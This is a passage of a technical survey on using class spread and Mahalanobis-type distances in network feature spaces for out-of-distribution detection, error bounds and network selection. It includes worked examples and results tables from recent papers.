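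The within-to-between-class ratio compares the spread of the classes with the gaps between them. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) rescales all features to length 1, then divides W, the average of rᵢ² over the classes, by B, the average squared distance of the prototypes from their common mean. Another version, common in work on neural collapse, is tr(V V_B⁺)/C, where C is the number of classes, V_B is the covariance of the prototypes, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This version ignores variation in directions where the prototypes do not differ.

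The silhouette compares each example's mean distance to the other members of its class, a, with its mean distance to the members of the nearest other class, b. Each example scores (b − a)/max(a, b), and the silhouette is the average over all examples. It is near 1 for compact, well-separated classes and negative when examples lie closer to another class than to their own. Computing it requires the distance between every pair of examples, which takes a lot of computation on a large training set.

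For each pair of classes, the Davies-Bouldin index adds the two classes' mean distances to their prototypes and divides the sum by the distance between the prototypes. It then takes the largest ratio for each class and averages these over all classes. A lower index means the classes are tighter relative to the distances between them.

Suppose two classes have a single feature and two examples each. In the tight version, class A has examples at −1 and 1, and class B has examples at 5 and 7. In the loose version, class A has examples at −2 and 2, and class B has examples at 4 and 8. The prototypes are at 0 and 6 in both versions.

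| Measure | Tight version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance | 1 | 4 |
| Root-mean-square radius | 1 | 2 |
| Within-to-between ratio (W/B) | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Silhouette | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Davies-Bouldin index | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Every measure gets worse from left to right, even though a nearest-prototype classifier makes no errors in either version. Multiplying the feature by 10 would change the first two rows but not the other three, which are ratios, so only the ratios are suitable for comparing different networks.

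### Scaling one input's distance

Suppose a class has a Gaussian distribution along one feature, and an input lies 2 units from the class prototype along that feature. If the class has a standard deviation of 0.5, the input is 4 standard deviations from the prototype, and only about one example in 16,000 from the class would lie farther away. If the standard deviation is 2, the input is 1 standard deviation from the prototype, and nearly a third of the class would lie farther away.

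A covariance shared by these two classes averages their variances, 0.25 and 4, to 2.125. The input is then 1.37 standard deviations from the class mean whichever class it belongs to, so the score does not flag it even when it is a clear outlier in the tight class.

Dividing by each class's own deviation fixes this but makes almost everything look close to a very loose class. Suppose the two prototypes are 6 apart and the input lies between them, 2 from the tight class and 4 from the loose one. The input is 4 standard deviations from the tight class but only 2 from the loose one, so a score that keeps the smallest value treats it as a slightly unusual member of the loose class. A class full of mislabelled images could therefore cause the score to miss many novel inputs. A Gaussian model with a separate covariance for each class partly compensates because its log density includes the term −½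 log det Vᵢ, which lowers the density of wide classes.

When there are too few examples to estimate a separate matrix for each class, an engineer can keep the shared V and divide each class's distances by the typical distance of its training examples. This corrects for how widely each class spreads but not for the shape of its cluster.

### Ranking classes by expected error

Spread should also indicate which classes the network is likely to get wrong, since wide classes overlap more. If two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds with prototypes 6 units apart, a nearest-prototype classifier errs when an example lies more than 3 units from its own prototype in the direction of the other. This happens to 0.13% of examples when the standard deviation is 1, 6.7% when it is 2, and 15.9% when it is 3.

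Real features are rarely Gaussian, but the spread and the gap alone give a general upper bound on the error. Let r be the distance from an example to the prototype of its true class, and let Δ be the smallest gap between any two prototypes.

1. By the triangle inequality, the example's distance to any other prototype is at least Δ − r.
2. If r is less than Δ/2, then Δ − r is more than Δ/2, so the true prototype is the nearest and the classification is right. An error therefore requires r ≥ Δ/2, or r² ≥ Δ²/4.
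3. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large: the chance that it reaches a value t is at most its mean divided by t. Applied to r² with t = Δ²/4, it gives

error ≤ 4 · (mean of r²) / Δ²

The mean here is over the inputs the classifier will receive. Training examples often lie closer to their prototypes than new inputs do, so computing the mean from training examples can make the bound too low.

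With two features, the mean of r² is 2σ², and the bound for the Gaussian example is far above the true error:

| Standard deviation | True error | Share of examples with r ≥ Δ/2 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 32% | 89% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 61% | 200% |

The third column shows the loss from the triangle inequality, which treats a step in any direction as a step straight towards the other prototype. The rest of the gap comes from Markov's inequality, which allows for the worst possible distribution of distances. Extra features make the bound much looser. With 512 features and a standard deviation of 1, the mean of r² is 512 and the bound is about 5,700%, although the true error is still 0.13%.

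These two quantities alone cannot give a smaller bound. Suppose three prototypes lie at 0, 6 and 12 on a line, and 90% of the middle class sits exactly on its prototype. The other 10% is split equally between points just below 3 and just above 9, past the midpoints between prototypes. All of that 10% goes to the wrong class, and the bound is 4 × 0.9/36, which is also 10%. To get a smaller bound, we need to know in which directions a class varies.

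In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) measured how much direction matters. Using DINOv3, an image network with seven billion weights trained without labels, they computed a prototype for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their classifier picked the class whose prototype direction best matched the features. They divided each class's radius by the length of its prototype to get a relative radius R, which ranged from 0.4 to 4.3.

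Accuracy fell as R rose, from 100% in the tightest classes to an average of about 61% in the loosest. But accuracy varied widely among classes with similar radii. The 89 classes with R between 1.2 and 1.3 averaged 90.4%, ranging from 61.8% to 99.6%. The general bound is useless for these classes. If all prototypes have the same length, no gap can exceed twice that length, so the bound is at least R², which is above 100%.

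The researchers then randomly rotated each class's deviations around its prototype. This kept every class's radius and prototype the same but broke any link between the deviations and the directions of the other prototypes. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. In 4,096 dimensions, random deviations of this size almost never point towards a rival class, and the researchers calculated that R would have to reach about 20 before errors appeared. The original errors therefore came from deviations that pointed towards particular rivals.

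Each class has only a few important rivals, which for leopards included snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. On average, the strongest competitor for 90% of a class's images was one of 14 rivals. Avidan and colleagues combined the radius, the variation towards 20 rivals and the overlaps between prototypes in a formula to predict accuracy. After they fitted one scale factor for the whole network, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the accuracy of individual classes. Spread towards the nearest rivals is therefore the better measure for ranking classes by expected error, with total radius as a rough substitute.

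These figures are for a prototype classifier, not for a network's own final layer. The difference seems modest for images. Across 15 image networks, a trained linear classifier was on average 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the prototype classifier, and the two classifiers' per-class accuracies had a correlation of 0.87. For language models that fill in masked words, the gap was 12 points and the correlation was 0.58.

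### Neural collapse

Training itself tightens the clusters. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when training continues after a classifier already gets its training examples right. They called the result neural collapse. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out its four properties:

- The features of each class shrink onto their prototype, so the within-class covariance approaches zero.
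- The prototypes spread out evenly. Measured from their common mean, they all have the same length, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest possible. The cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120° for three classes, 96° for ten and just over 90° for 1,000.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's prototype, again measured from the common mean.
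- The final layer's decisions become the same as those of a nearest-prototype classifier.

The fourth property means that, in a fully collapsed network, the error bound applies to the network's own predictions. Few networks collapse fully. An even arrangement of C prototypes needs at least C − 1 features, so a vision transformer with 768 features cannot form one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The networks that Avidan and colleagues studied were far from collapse, with radii comparable to the length of the prototypes.

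Collapse is also a property of the training examples, and new inputs may not share it. Alqithami cites a theoretical analysis of small networks in which collapse coexists with poor accuracy on new data when the data contain little signal. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews other work that found collapse extended to new examples, and even to new classes, after training on enough classes with many samples each.

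If the clusters collapsed completely, the training data would have no variation left by which to scale distance scores. Lampel and colleagues ran into a related problem when training the final layer on points drawn around each prototype. As the clusters shrink, the layer ends up training on only one distinct point per class, and nothing constrains its behaviour between those points. The researchers solve this by adding a minimum spread to every covariance matrix.

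### MahaVar: the variance of distances to all classes

Neural collapse suggests another way to score a single input. A normal input should be close to one prototype and about equally far from all the others, so its distances should vary a lot from class to class. An OOD input between the clusters has no such favourite, and its distances should be more alike. Kim and Yoon add this variance to the usual score:

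score = −minᵢ d²(z, μᵢ) + α · Varᵢ[ d²(z, μᵢ) ]

Here d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance for features rescaled to length 1, the variance is taken over the classes, and α sets the weight of the variance. A high score means the input looks familiar.

For example, suppose three prototypes are 6 apart from one another. Without the rescaling, a normal input might have squared distances of 10, 46 and 46 to them, and an OOD input nearer the centre might have 10, 19 and 22. The nearest distance is the same, so the ordinary score cannot separate the two inputs. The variances of the squared distances are 288 and 26, so with α = 0.05 the scores that include the variance are 4.4 and −8.7.

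Like the class probabilities of the Gaussian model, the variance depends only on the differences between distances. MahaVar therefore combines an absolute distance with a signal closely related to output confidence.

The variance can also raise the score of an input that overshoots its class. In the earlier two-prototype example, the point (−6, 0) overshoots A and has squared distances of 9 and 36, with a variance of 182. With α = 0.05, its score is 0.1, while the ordinary member of A at (2, 0) scores −0.9, so the outlier is rated as more familiar. Rescaling features to length 1 limits how far an input can overshoot, which may be one reason why MahaVar works better with this rescaling.

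Kim and Yoon prove that normal inputs have higher variance than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs if the classes are compact, the prototypes are evenly spread and the OOD input's features are at a large enough angle from every prototype. The last condition excludes many difficult cases. A stronger version of the theorem covers all OOD inputs, but it requires normal inputs to deviate from their prototypes only in directions that the prototypes span. Kim and Yoon call this an idealised limit.

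They tested the score on networks trained on three datasets. The table gives AUROC and FPR@95 in percent, averaged over six OOD collections for each CIFAR dataset and over five collections and three networks for ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ is Müller and Hein's score, which uses rescaled features and has no variance term.

| Training data | MSP | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 / 51.3 | 90.8 / 49.6 | 91.1 / 45.6 |
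| CIFAR-100 | 78.7 / 79.9 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 83.8 / 68.0 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 / 66.4 | 87.8 / 47.4 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

The gains over Mahalanobis++ are consistent but small, and on CIFAR-10 the distance to nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC (91.8%). On ImageNet, the variance alone reached only 59.9%, so it is useful only as a supplement. Adding it improved AUROC by about 1.2 points on the two networks with more features than classes, but by only 0.3 on the vision transformer, which has fewer features (768) than classes, as the theory would suggest. The researchers chose α for ImageNet using validation images from one of the five OOD collections in the test, which may have improved the results slightly. They tested only OOD detection, so the results do not show whether the variance helps to find misclassified images of known classes.

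### Tight clusters and small changes to the input

Every measure of spread so far is computed from the features of unaltered inputs, so none of them show how quickly the features change when the input changes. For example, a classifier might have one input number x, where class A covers values from −1 to −0.01 and class B covers values from 0.01 to 1. Its single feature is −1 for all of A and 1 for all of B, and rises steeply between them. Both classes have a radius of zero and their prototypes are 2 apart, so the error bound is zero. But adding only 0.02 to an input at x = −0.01 moves it from class A to class B.

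Alqithami tested networks for this weakness after training some of them with a penalty on the within-to-between ratio. The task was ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the networks had labels for 60% of the training images. On normal images, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points to 73.4%, and a ResNet-18's by 1.8 points. But in related experiments on the same task, accuracy fell to nearly zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that search for harmful pixel changes. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks trained without any defence usually do about as badly, so the tighter clusters offered no visible protection.

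### Judging a test set

In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) use spread to judge test data. For each class, they compute the mean Euclidean distance from the test examples to the prototype of the training examples, then average these means over the classes. A high value is a good sign, because a test set with about the same value as the training data contains mostly typical inputs and leaves the network's behaviour on unusual ones untested.

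They compared this measure with mutation testing, in which engineers introduce faults into the training process, retrain the network and check whether the test set exposes the difference. This is slow because each fault requires retraining. The researchers used 129 faulty networks that recognize handwritten digits, house numbers or traffic signs. They scored the original test sets and sets of unusual images that they had generated automatically to cause errors.

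Class dispersion had a correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score. An existing measure, based on distances to the nearest training examples, had a correlation of 0.25 and took 36 times as long to compute on average. The comparison probably favours dispersion, because images chosen because they cause errors are likely both to lie far from their true class's prototype and to make networks disagree. The correlation might be lower among ordinary test sets. Dispersion also requires the true labels, so it cannot flag an individual prediction once the network is in use.

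### Judging a network

Among networks with similar accuracy, the one with the tightest classes may be the worst choice for new tasks. Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate and amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All had at least 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on the test images. The researchers froze each network, trained a new linear layer on its features to classify CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images, and judged the network by that layer's accuracy.

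They looked for properties of the CIFAR-10 features that predicted this accuracy. One was the participation ratio, which estimates in how many directions a class varies:

(Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

where the λₖ are the variances along the principal components of the class. Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2, while variances of 4 and 0.25 give 1.12. Two others came from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate classes. Effective dimension counts the directions of variation that matter for separation, and effective utility falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

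Networks with higher values on these measures did better on the new classes. Test accuracy and the within-to-between ratio used for neural collapse were weaker or less consistent predictors. A plausible explanation is that too much compression removes features that the new classes need but the original ones do not. This fits the earlier example, in which a network trained on cats but not dogs placed dogs among the cats.

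The researchers then applied effective dimension and utility to 20 ImageNet designs for which the PyTorch software library offers two sets of trained weights. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Across nine new tasks, the measures favoured one set in 126 comparisons, and that set was the better one in 92 of them (73%). Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. However, the measures favoured the newer weights for just one design in those comparisons, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126. Most of the success therefore came from a general difference between the two training recipes. For the largest vision transformer, the measures were right on only one of the nine tasks.

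The findings do not carry over to known classes in changed conditions. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from the same ten classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

Tighter classes do not necessarily explain the accuracy of larger networks either. Avidan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes from two families, DINOv3 for images and Qwen3 for language. For the language models, the classes were 320 common words in children's stories, and the task was to predict the next word from the hidden features just before it.

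| Network | Mean relative radius | Variation along own prototype ÷ variation towards strongest rival | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, smallest | 1.68 | 1.06 | 70.6% |
| DINOv3, second largest | 1.29 | 1.59 | 85.5% |
| DINOv3, largest | 1.50 | 2.01 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3, smallest | 1.98 | 0.85 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3, largest | 2.20 | 1.01 | 56.6% |

The largest Qwen3 model had wider classes than the smallest and was 16 percentage points more accurate. In DINOv3, the classes became tighter up to the second-largest network and then wider again, with no loss of accuracy. The direction of the variation within classes did change consistently with network size. In larger networks, more of the variation lay along the class's own prototype, where it mostly makes the feature vector longer or shorter, and less of it pointed towards the strongest rival class. The prototypes of rival classes also overlapped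 less.

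## Choosing the layer and preparing the features

Before measuring distance or spread, an engineer has to choose the layer, the examples that define the prototypes, the form of the covariance matrix and whether to rescale the features. These choices can matter as much as the distance formula. On one ImageNet network described below, rescaling alone cut the Mahalanobis detector's FPR@95 from 58% to 31%.

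### Penultimate or earlier layer

Müller and Hein note that researchers now mostly compute Mahalanobis distance from the penultimate layer alone. Its features separate the known classes well, and it produces a single vector per image. But training pushes this layer, more than any other, to discard everything except the differences between classes.

Earlier layers keep more of the differences between inputs than the last layer does. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at several depths of a CIFAR-10 network. The earlier layers often did better than the last one, for example on photographs of scenes and on images altered to fool the network. An earlier layer of an image network usually produces a grid of values for each feature, so they averaged over each grid to get one number per feature.

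A layer that is too early has the opposite problem, because its features may not yet separate the classes. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a rule for finding a layer in between. For every layer, they compute:

- the accuracy of a nearest-prototype classifier on validation images
- the within-class variance divided by the total variance

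The method discards layers with a ratio below 0.2 and uses the most accurate of the rest. For example, if the last three layers have accuracies of 78%, 88% and 94% and ratios of 0.60, 0.31 and 0.08, it discards the third and uses the second. If a ratio is very close to 0.2, the method joins the features of the layers on either side of the cut-off.

With equal class sizes, the total variance is W + B, so a within-to-total ratio of 0.2 corresponds to a within-to-between ratio of 0.25. Jimenez and Katzfuss report that detectors at the chosen layer matched or outperformed methods that require special training. Choosing the layer this way requires only normal images, but the value 0.2 is a rule of thumb.

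### Combining several layers

Lee and colleagues avoid choosing by using every layer. Each layer ℓ has its own prototypes and shared covariance, which give a score M_ℓ, and the final score is a weighted sum:

α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_L M_L

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns the layer weights by separating normal validation inputs from abnormal ones. Layers that do not help separate them get weights near zero.

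Combining layers alone gave most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. It raised AUROC from 93.9% to 98.4% and cut FPR@95 from 45.5% to 8.6%. Slightly changing the input pixels alone worked about as well (98.3% AUROC), and using both methods raised AUROC to 99.1%.

The drawback of logistic regression is that it needs examples of abnormal inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi's tuning results suggest that weights that work well on images of house numbers may not work as well on images of unfamiliar animals.

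### A neighbour vote at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, combine layers without learned weights. Their method counts the labels of nearby training images:

1. At each of L layers, find the k training images with the closest features. This gives L × k labels.
2. For each class, count the neighbours that have a different label.
3. Do the same for a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training, using each image's true class.
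4. Give each class a p-value, the share of calibration images with a higher count than the new image has for that class.
5. Predict the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose three layers with k = 5 give 15 neighbours in total, 13 apes and 2 bears. The number of neighbours with a different label is then 2 for "ape" and 13 for "bear". If 30 of 200 calibration images have a count above 2 and none has a count above 13, the p-values are 0.15 and 0. The method predicts "ape" with a credibility of 0.15, meaning that only 15% of calibration images had less support from their neighbours.

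Using every layer helps against attacks. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, explain that a small harmful change to the pixels usually grows as it passes through the network, so the neighbours in early layers still have the right label while those in later layers have the wrong one. This disagreement lowers the credibility. An attacker who knows about the method can make an image resemble a training image of the wrong class at the first layer, so that the later layers agree too. Many of the images this attack produced looked ambiguous to people as well.

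Papernot and McDaniel measured credibility below 10% on rotated images and images of unknown classes, compared with softmax confidence of 20% to 50%. The two numbers are on different scales, so comparing them does not show how many normal images would also score below 10%. The vote also ignores how far away the neighbours are, so an image far from all the training data can still get high credibility if its neighbours share a label at every layer. The method has to store and search the training features of every layer.

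### Which examples define the prototypes

A class prototype does not need many training examples. With D features and n examples, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance between the estimated prototype and the true class mean is D/n. For 768 features and 50 examples, this is about 15, or 2% of the typical squared distance between an example and its class's true mean, which is 768.

An engineer can also add a class without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues average the new class's features to get its prototype and update the shared covariance to

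V ← C/(C + 1) · V + 1/(C + 1) · V_new

where C is the number of existing classes and V_new is the new class's own covariance. This works only if the existing features distinguish the new class from the old ones.

### Shared or per-class covariance

Estimating a covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating a prototype. The matrix is symmetric, so for 768 features it has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries. A class of 50 examples supplies only 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers. The resulting matrix has no inverse, as with a single CIFAR-100 class, and its estimated variance is zero in 719 of the 768 directions.

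Adding a small constant λ to every variance makes the matrix invertible, but it also gives each of the 719 empty directions a weight of 1/λ. If λ is small, these directions dominate the score, which becomes close to an ordinary Euclidean distance within them. Blending each class's matrix with the shared one is safer because the shared matrix provides an estimate for the empty directions. With few examples per class, a fully shared matrix is the simplest choice.

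Even a shared matrix can fit its own training data too closely. Averaged over the training examples, the squared distance to the example's own prototype equals the number of features exactly, because V comes from those same deviations. New examples lie farther out. Suppose there are 100 classes of 50 examples each, all Gaussian with the same true covariance and 768 features. The expected squared distance of a new example from its own prototype is

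768 × (1 + 1/50) × 5,000 / (5,000 − 100 − 768 − 1) ≈ 948

A threshold that accepts 95% of the training examples would be near 827 and reject about 99% of new examples from the same classes. Engineers should therefore compute prototypes and covariance from the training set but set thresholds on held-out images. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the same effect is only about 0.2%.

Using a separate covariance matrix for each class can be difficult even with a large dataset. Müller and Hein report that Gaussian models more flexible than those with a shared covariance matrix have worked on small tasks with specially trained networks, but that nobody has yet adapted them successfully to existing ImageNet networks.

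### How feature length distorts the distance

A class with long feature vectors often has a wide spread too. Suppose class A's features have a length of about 10 and a standard deviation of 1 at right angles to the prototype, and class B's have a length of 40 and a standard deviation of 4. The shared variance is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9. An outlier 5 units to the side of A's prototype is then 1.7 standard deviations away. An ordinary member of B, 8 units to the side of B's prototype, is 2.7 away, so the score ranks the outlier as more familiar.

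Müller and Hein found this kind of distortion in SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The fitted Gaussian model implies that feature lengths vary little within each class, but the real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Images with longer features got larger distances, whether or not they belonged to a known class. Plain black images tend to activate the network weakly, so their features are short and the detector often accepts them.

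Mahalanobis++ corrects this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the prototypes, the covariance and the distances. In the example, this gives both classes a sideways standard deviation of about 0.1. The outlier is then about 4.5 standard deviations from A, and the ordinary member of B is about 2 standard deviations from its prototype.

The researchers also measured how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance, averaging the squared relative difference over random directions. Rescaling reduced this average from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. The shared matrix therefore fitted better but still not closely, since 0.12 corresponds to a typical difference of about 35%.

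They tested the correction on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections. The average FPR@95 was:

| Score | Original features | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

For comparison, maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 52.7% and nearest-neighbour distance 48.9%. ViM, which combines the class scores with the size of the part of the features outside the training data's main directions, averaged 41.9%. Rescaling helped most on NINCO, a collection whose creators removed images of ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B improved there from 58.2% to 31.3%. Rescaling also corrected the failures on artificial images. For three networks, the ordinary detector had an FPR of at least 10% on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 noise collections, while the rescaled detector stayed below 10% on all 17 for each network.

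Rescaling made the Mahalanobis score worse on only three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved much as the Gaussian model predicts. On the larger one, FPR@95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Rescaling can discard useful information when feature length causes no distortion.

### Choosing how much to rescale

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, turn this all-or-nothing choice into a continuous one. They replace z with

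z / ‖z‖^β

The new vector has the same direction and a length of ‖z‖^(1−β). The table compares z = (3, 4), which has length 5, with a vector four times as long.

| Original features | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4), length 5 | (1.34, 1.79), length 2.24 | (0.6, 0.8), length 1 |
| (12, 16) | (12, 16), length 20 | (2.68, 3.58), length 4.47 | (0.6, 0.8), length 1 |

The longer vector is 4 times as long as the shorter one at β = 0, twice as long at β = 0.5 and the same length at β = 1. Negative values of β exaggerate differences in length. Values above 1 make the longest vectors the shortest.

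The researchers first looked for properties of normal images' features that predict how well a Mahalanobis detector works. They compared transformers from several families (ViT, DeiT3, BEiTv2, EVA02, CLIP, MAE and DINOv2) of different sizes and with different training data. They used ImageNet for the known classes and the same five OOD collections as Müller and Hein. Classification accuracy did not predict detection performance well. Relative Mahalanobis distance helped most on networks that had been trained on a larger image collection but not on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It cut FPR@95 from 53.2% to 39.8% for one such ViT, but raised it from 33.8% to 41.4% for DINOv2.

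The best predictor was a product of two quantities:

- Local intrinsic dimension, m, estimates how many directions the features fill around a typical image. If it is m, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^m. The researchers estimate it from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours.
- Within-class spectral slope, s, measures how quickly the variances in V fall from the widest direction to the narrowest. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the sorted variances. With |s| = 0.01, each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, and the 768th has about 1/2,000 of the first.

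Mahalanobis detection worked better in networks with a lower m|s|. The researchers suggest that reliable detection requires tighter classes when features have few local directions than when they have many. This could explain why the two quantities compensate for each other, but not why a lower product is better.

To choose β without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues compute m|s| on held-out ImageNet training images for values of β from −2 to 2. They average the results at the two ends of the range and choose the β in between whose m|s| is farthest from that average. For most networks, m|s| rises and then falls as β increases, so the rule picks its maximum. A lower m|s| was better when comparing networks, but the researchers say that a pattern across networks need not hold within one. They connect the rule to how much the logarithm of the score varies among normal images. A related formula had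 a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with this variation, so the evidence for the rule is mainly its empirical results.

The table gives FPR@95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD collections. All 12 networks had their final training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A label such as "21k" means the network first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about that many classes.

| Network | MSP | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Mahalanobis, β = 0 | Mahalanobis, β = 1 | Mahalanobis, chosen β |
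|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2 | 52.2 | 42.6 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| ViT | 56.5 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| ViT, 21k | 53.7 | 47.7 | 36.1 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-Large, 21k | 44.8 | 34.3 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| DeiT3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.2 |
| DeiT3, 21k | 56.7 | 37.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| DeiT3-Large, 22k | 58.1 | 35.9 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 |
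| EVA02 | 53.2 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| EVA02, 21k | 53.0 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 40.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
| CLIP | 55.2 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| CLIP, 12k | 49.0 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| CLIP-Large, 12k | 45.0 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 29.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| Average | 52.7 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |

The chosen β did better than both fixed values on seven of the 12 networks, but its average lead over β = 1 was only 0.7 points. It helps mainly on networks where full rescaling does harm. On the two ViTs pretrained on the larger collection, it avoided a loss of about 3 points, and it kept most of the gains on the other networks. For relative Mahalanobis distance, the averages were 37.2% at β = 0, 36.1% at β = 1 and 35.8% with the chosen β.

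Choosing β does not make Mahalanobis distance work well for every network. On a wider set of 21 networks, its FPR@95 with the chosen β averaged 37.2%, barely better than with β = 1 (37.6%) or ViM's average (37.7%). For an EVA02 network whose final training was on the larger collection, its FPR@95 with the chosen β was 50.6%, worse than MSP (44.6%) and ViM (32.9%).

### Feature collapse

Rescaling also cannot restore information that the features no longer contain. In feature collapse, a network gives nearly identical features to different inputs, including inputs from outside the training distribution. In neural collapse, a related effect, the training examples of each class cluster tightly. A detector can still work in that case, as long as unfamiliar inputs fall outside the clusters.

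Researchers describe the desired behaviour with a two-sided condition. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂ at distance d(x₁, x₂), the distance between their features should satisfy

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features far. Defining d is difficult. Two photographs of the same ape can differ in almost every pixel, so preserving pixel distances may preserve many differences that do not matter.

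*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ, an early attempt to train networks this way. DUQ replaces the softmax layer with a similarity to a learned centre e_c for each class c:

K_c = exp( −‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

Here W_c is a weight matrix for the class, n is the number of entries in e_c, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, an average squared gap of 0.01 per entry gives a similarity of 0.61, and a gap of 0.04 gives 0.14. The similarities need not sum to 1, so an unfamiliar input can get a low value for every class. During training, each centre follows a moving average of its class's features. A penalty on how the similarities respond to changes in the input discourages collapse.

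*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to produce a reasonable classifier with a ResNet-50 on larger tasks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers suspected that DUQ's penalty was the cause and replaced it with spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

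*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU, 2021) uses spectral normalization from the start and keeps the ordinary softmax classifier. It relies on residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g changes by at most c times as much as its input, with c below 1, then by the triangle inequality the distance between two outputs is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance between the inputs. This guarantee weakens with depth. For c = 0.5, ten layers can shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it to about 58 times that size.

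After training, DDU fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class. Low density under these Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar input, while high softmax entropy indicates an ambiguous one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* attributes the weak results of earlier methods to feature collapse. One of those methods had an AUROC of 74% when distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. But Lee and colleagues' plain Mahalanobis score reached 93.9% on the same pair without a constraint on training, so such a constraint is not always necessary.

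Both methods now serve mainly as baselines and as options when speed matters. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that the methods' reliability depends on the network's design and training. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adds that spectral normalization requires a fixed input size, which is a problem for high-resolution images.

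### Networks trained on one kind of image

Collapse can be severe when all the training images are of the same kind. A network that classifies tissue under a microscope does not need to represent what distinguishes a microscope image from a satellite photograph, because that difference does not help it identify the tissue type. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied eight such datasets, including tissue, satellite, food and rock images. In six of them, the features of a ResNet-50 varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. The rock and waste-sorting images differed more within each class, and their features varied in many more directions.

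To restore the lost directions, the researchers used DINOv2, a network trained without labels on varied images, as a teacher. They removed from its features the directions that separate the known classes, then trained the ResNet-50 to predict both what remained and the class labels. The ResNet-50 runs without DINOv2 after training.

The table shows results for Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets. Here FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, so the figures are not comparable with those above.

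| Features | Images of another kind | Unknown classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
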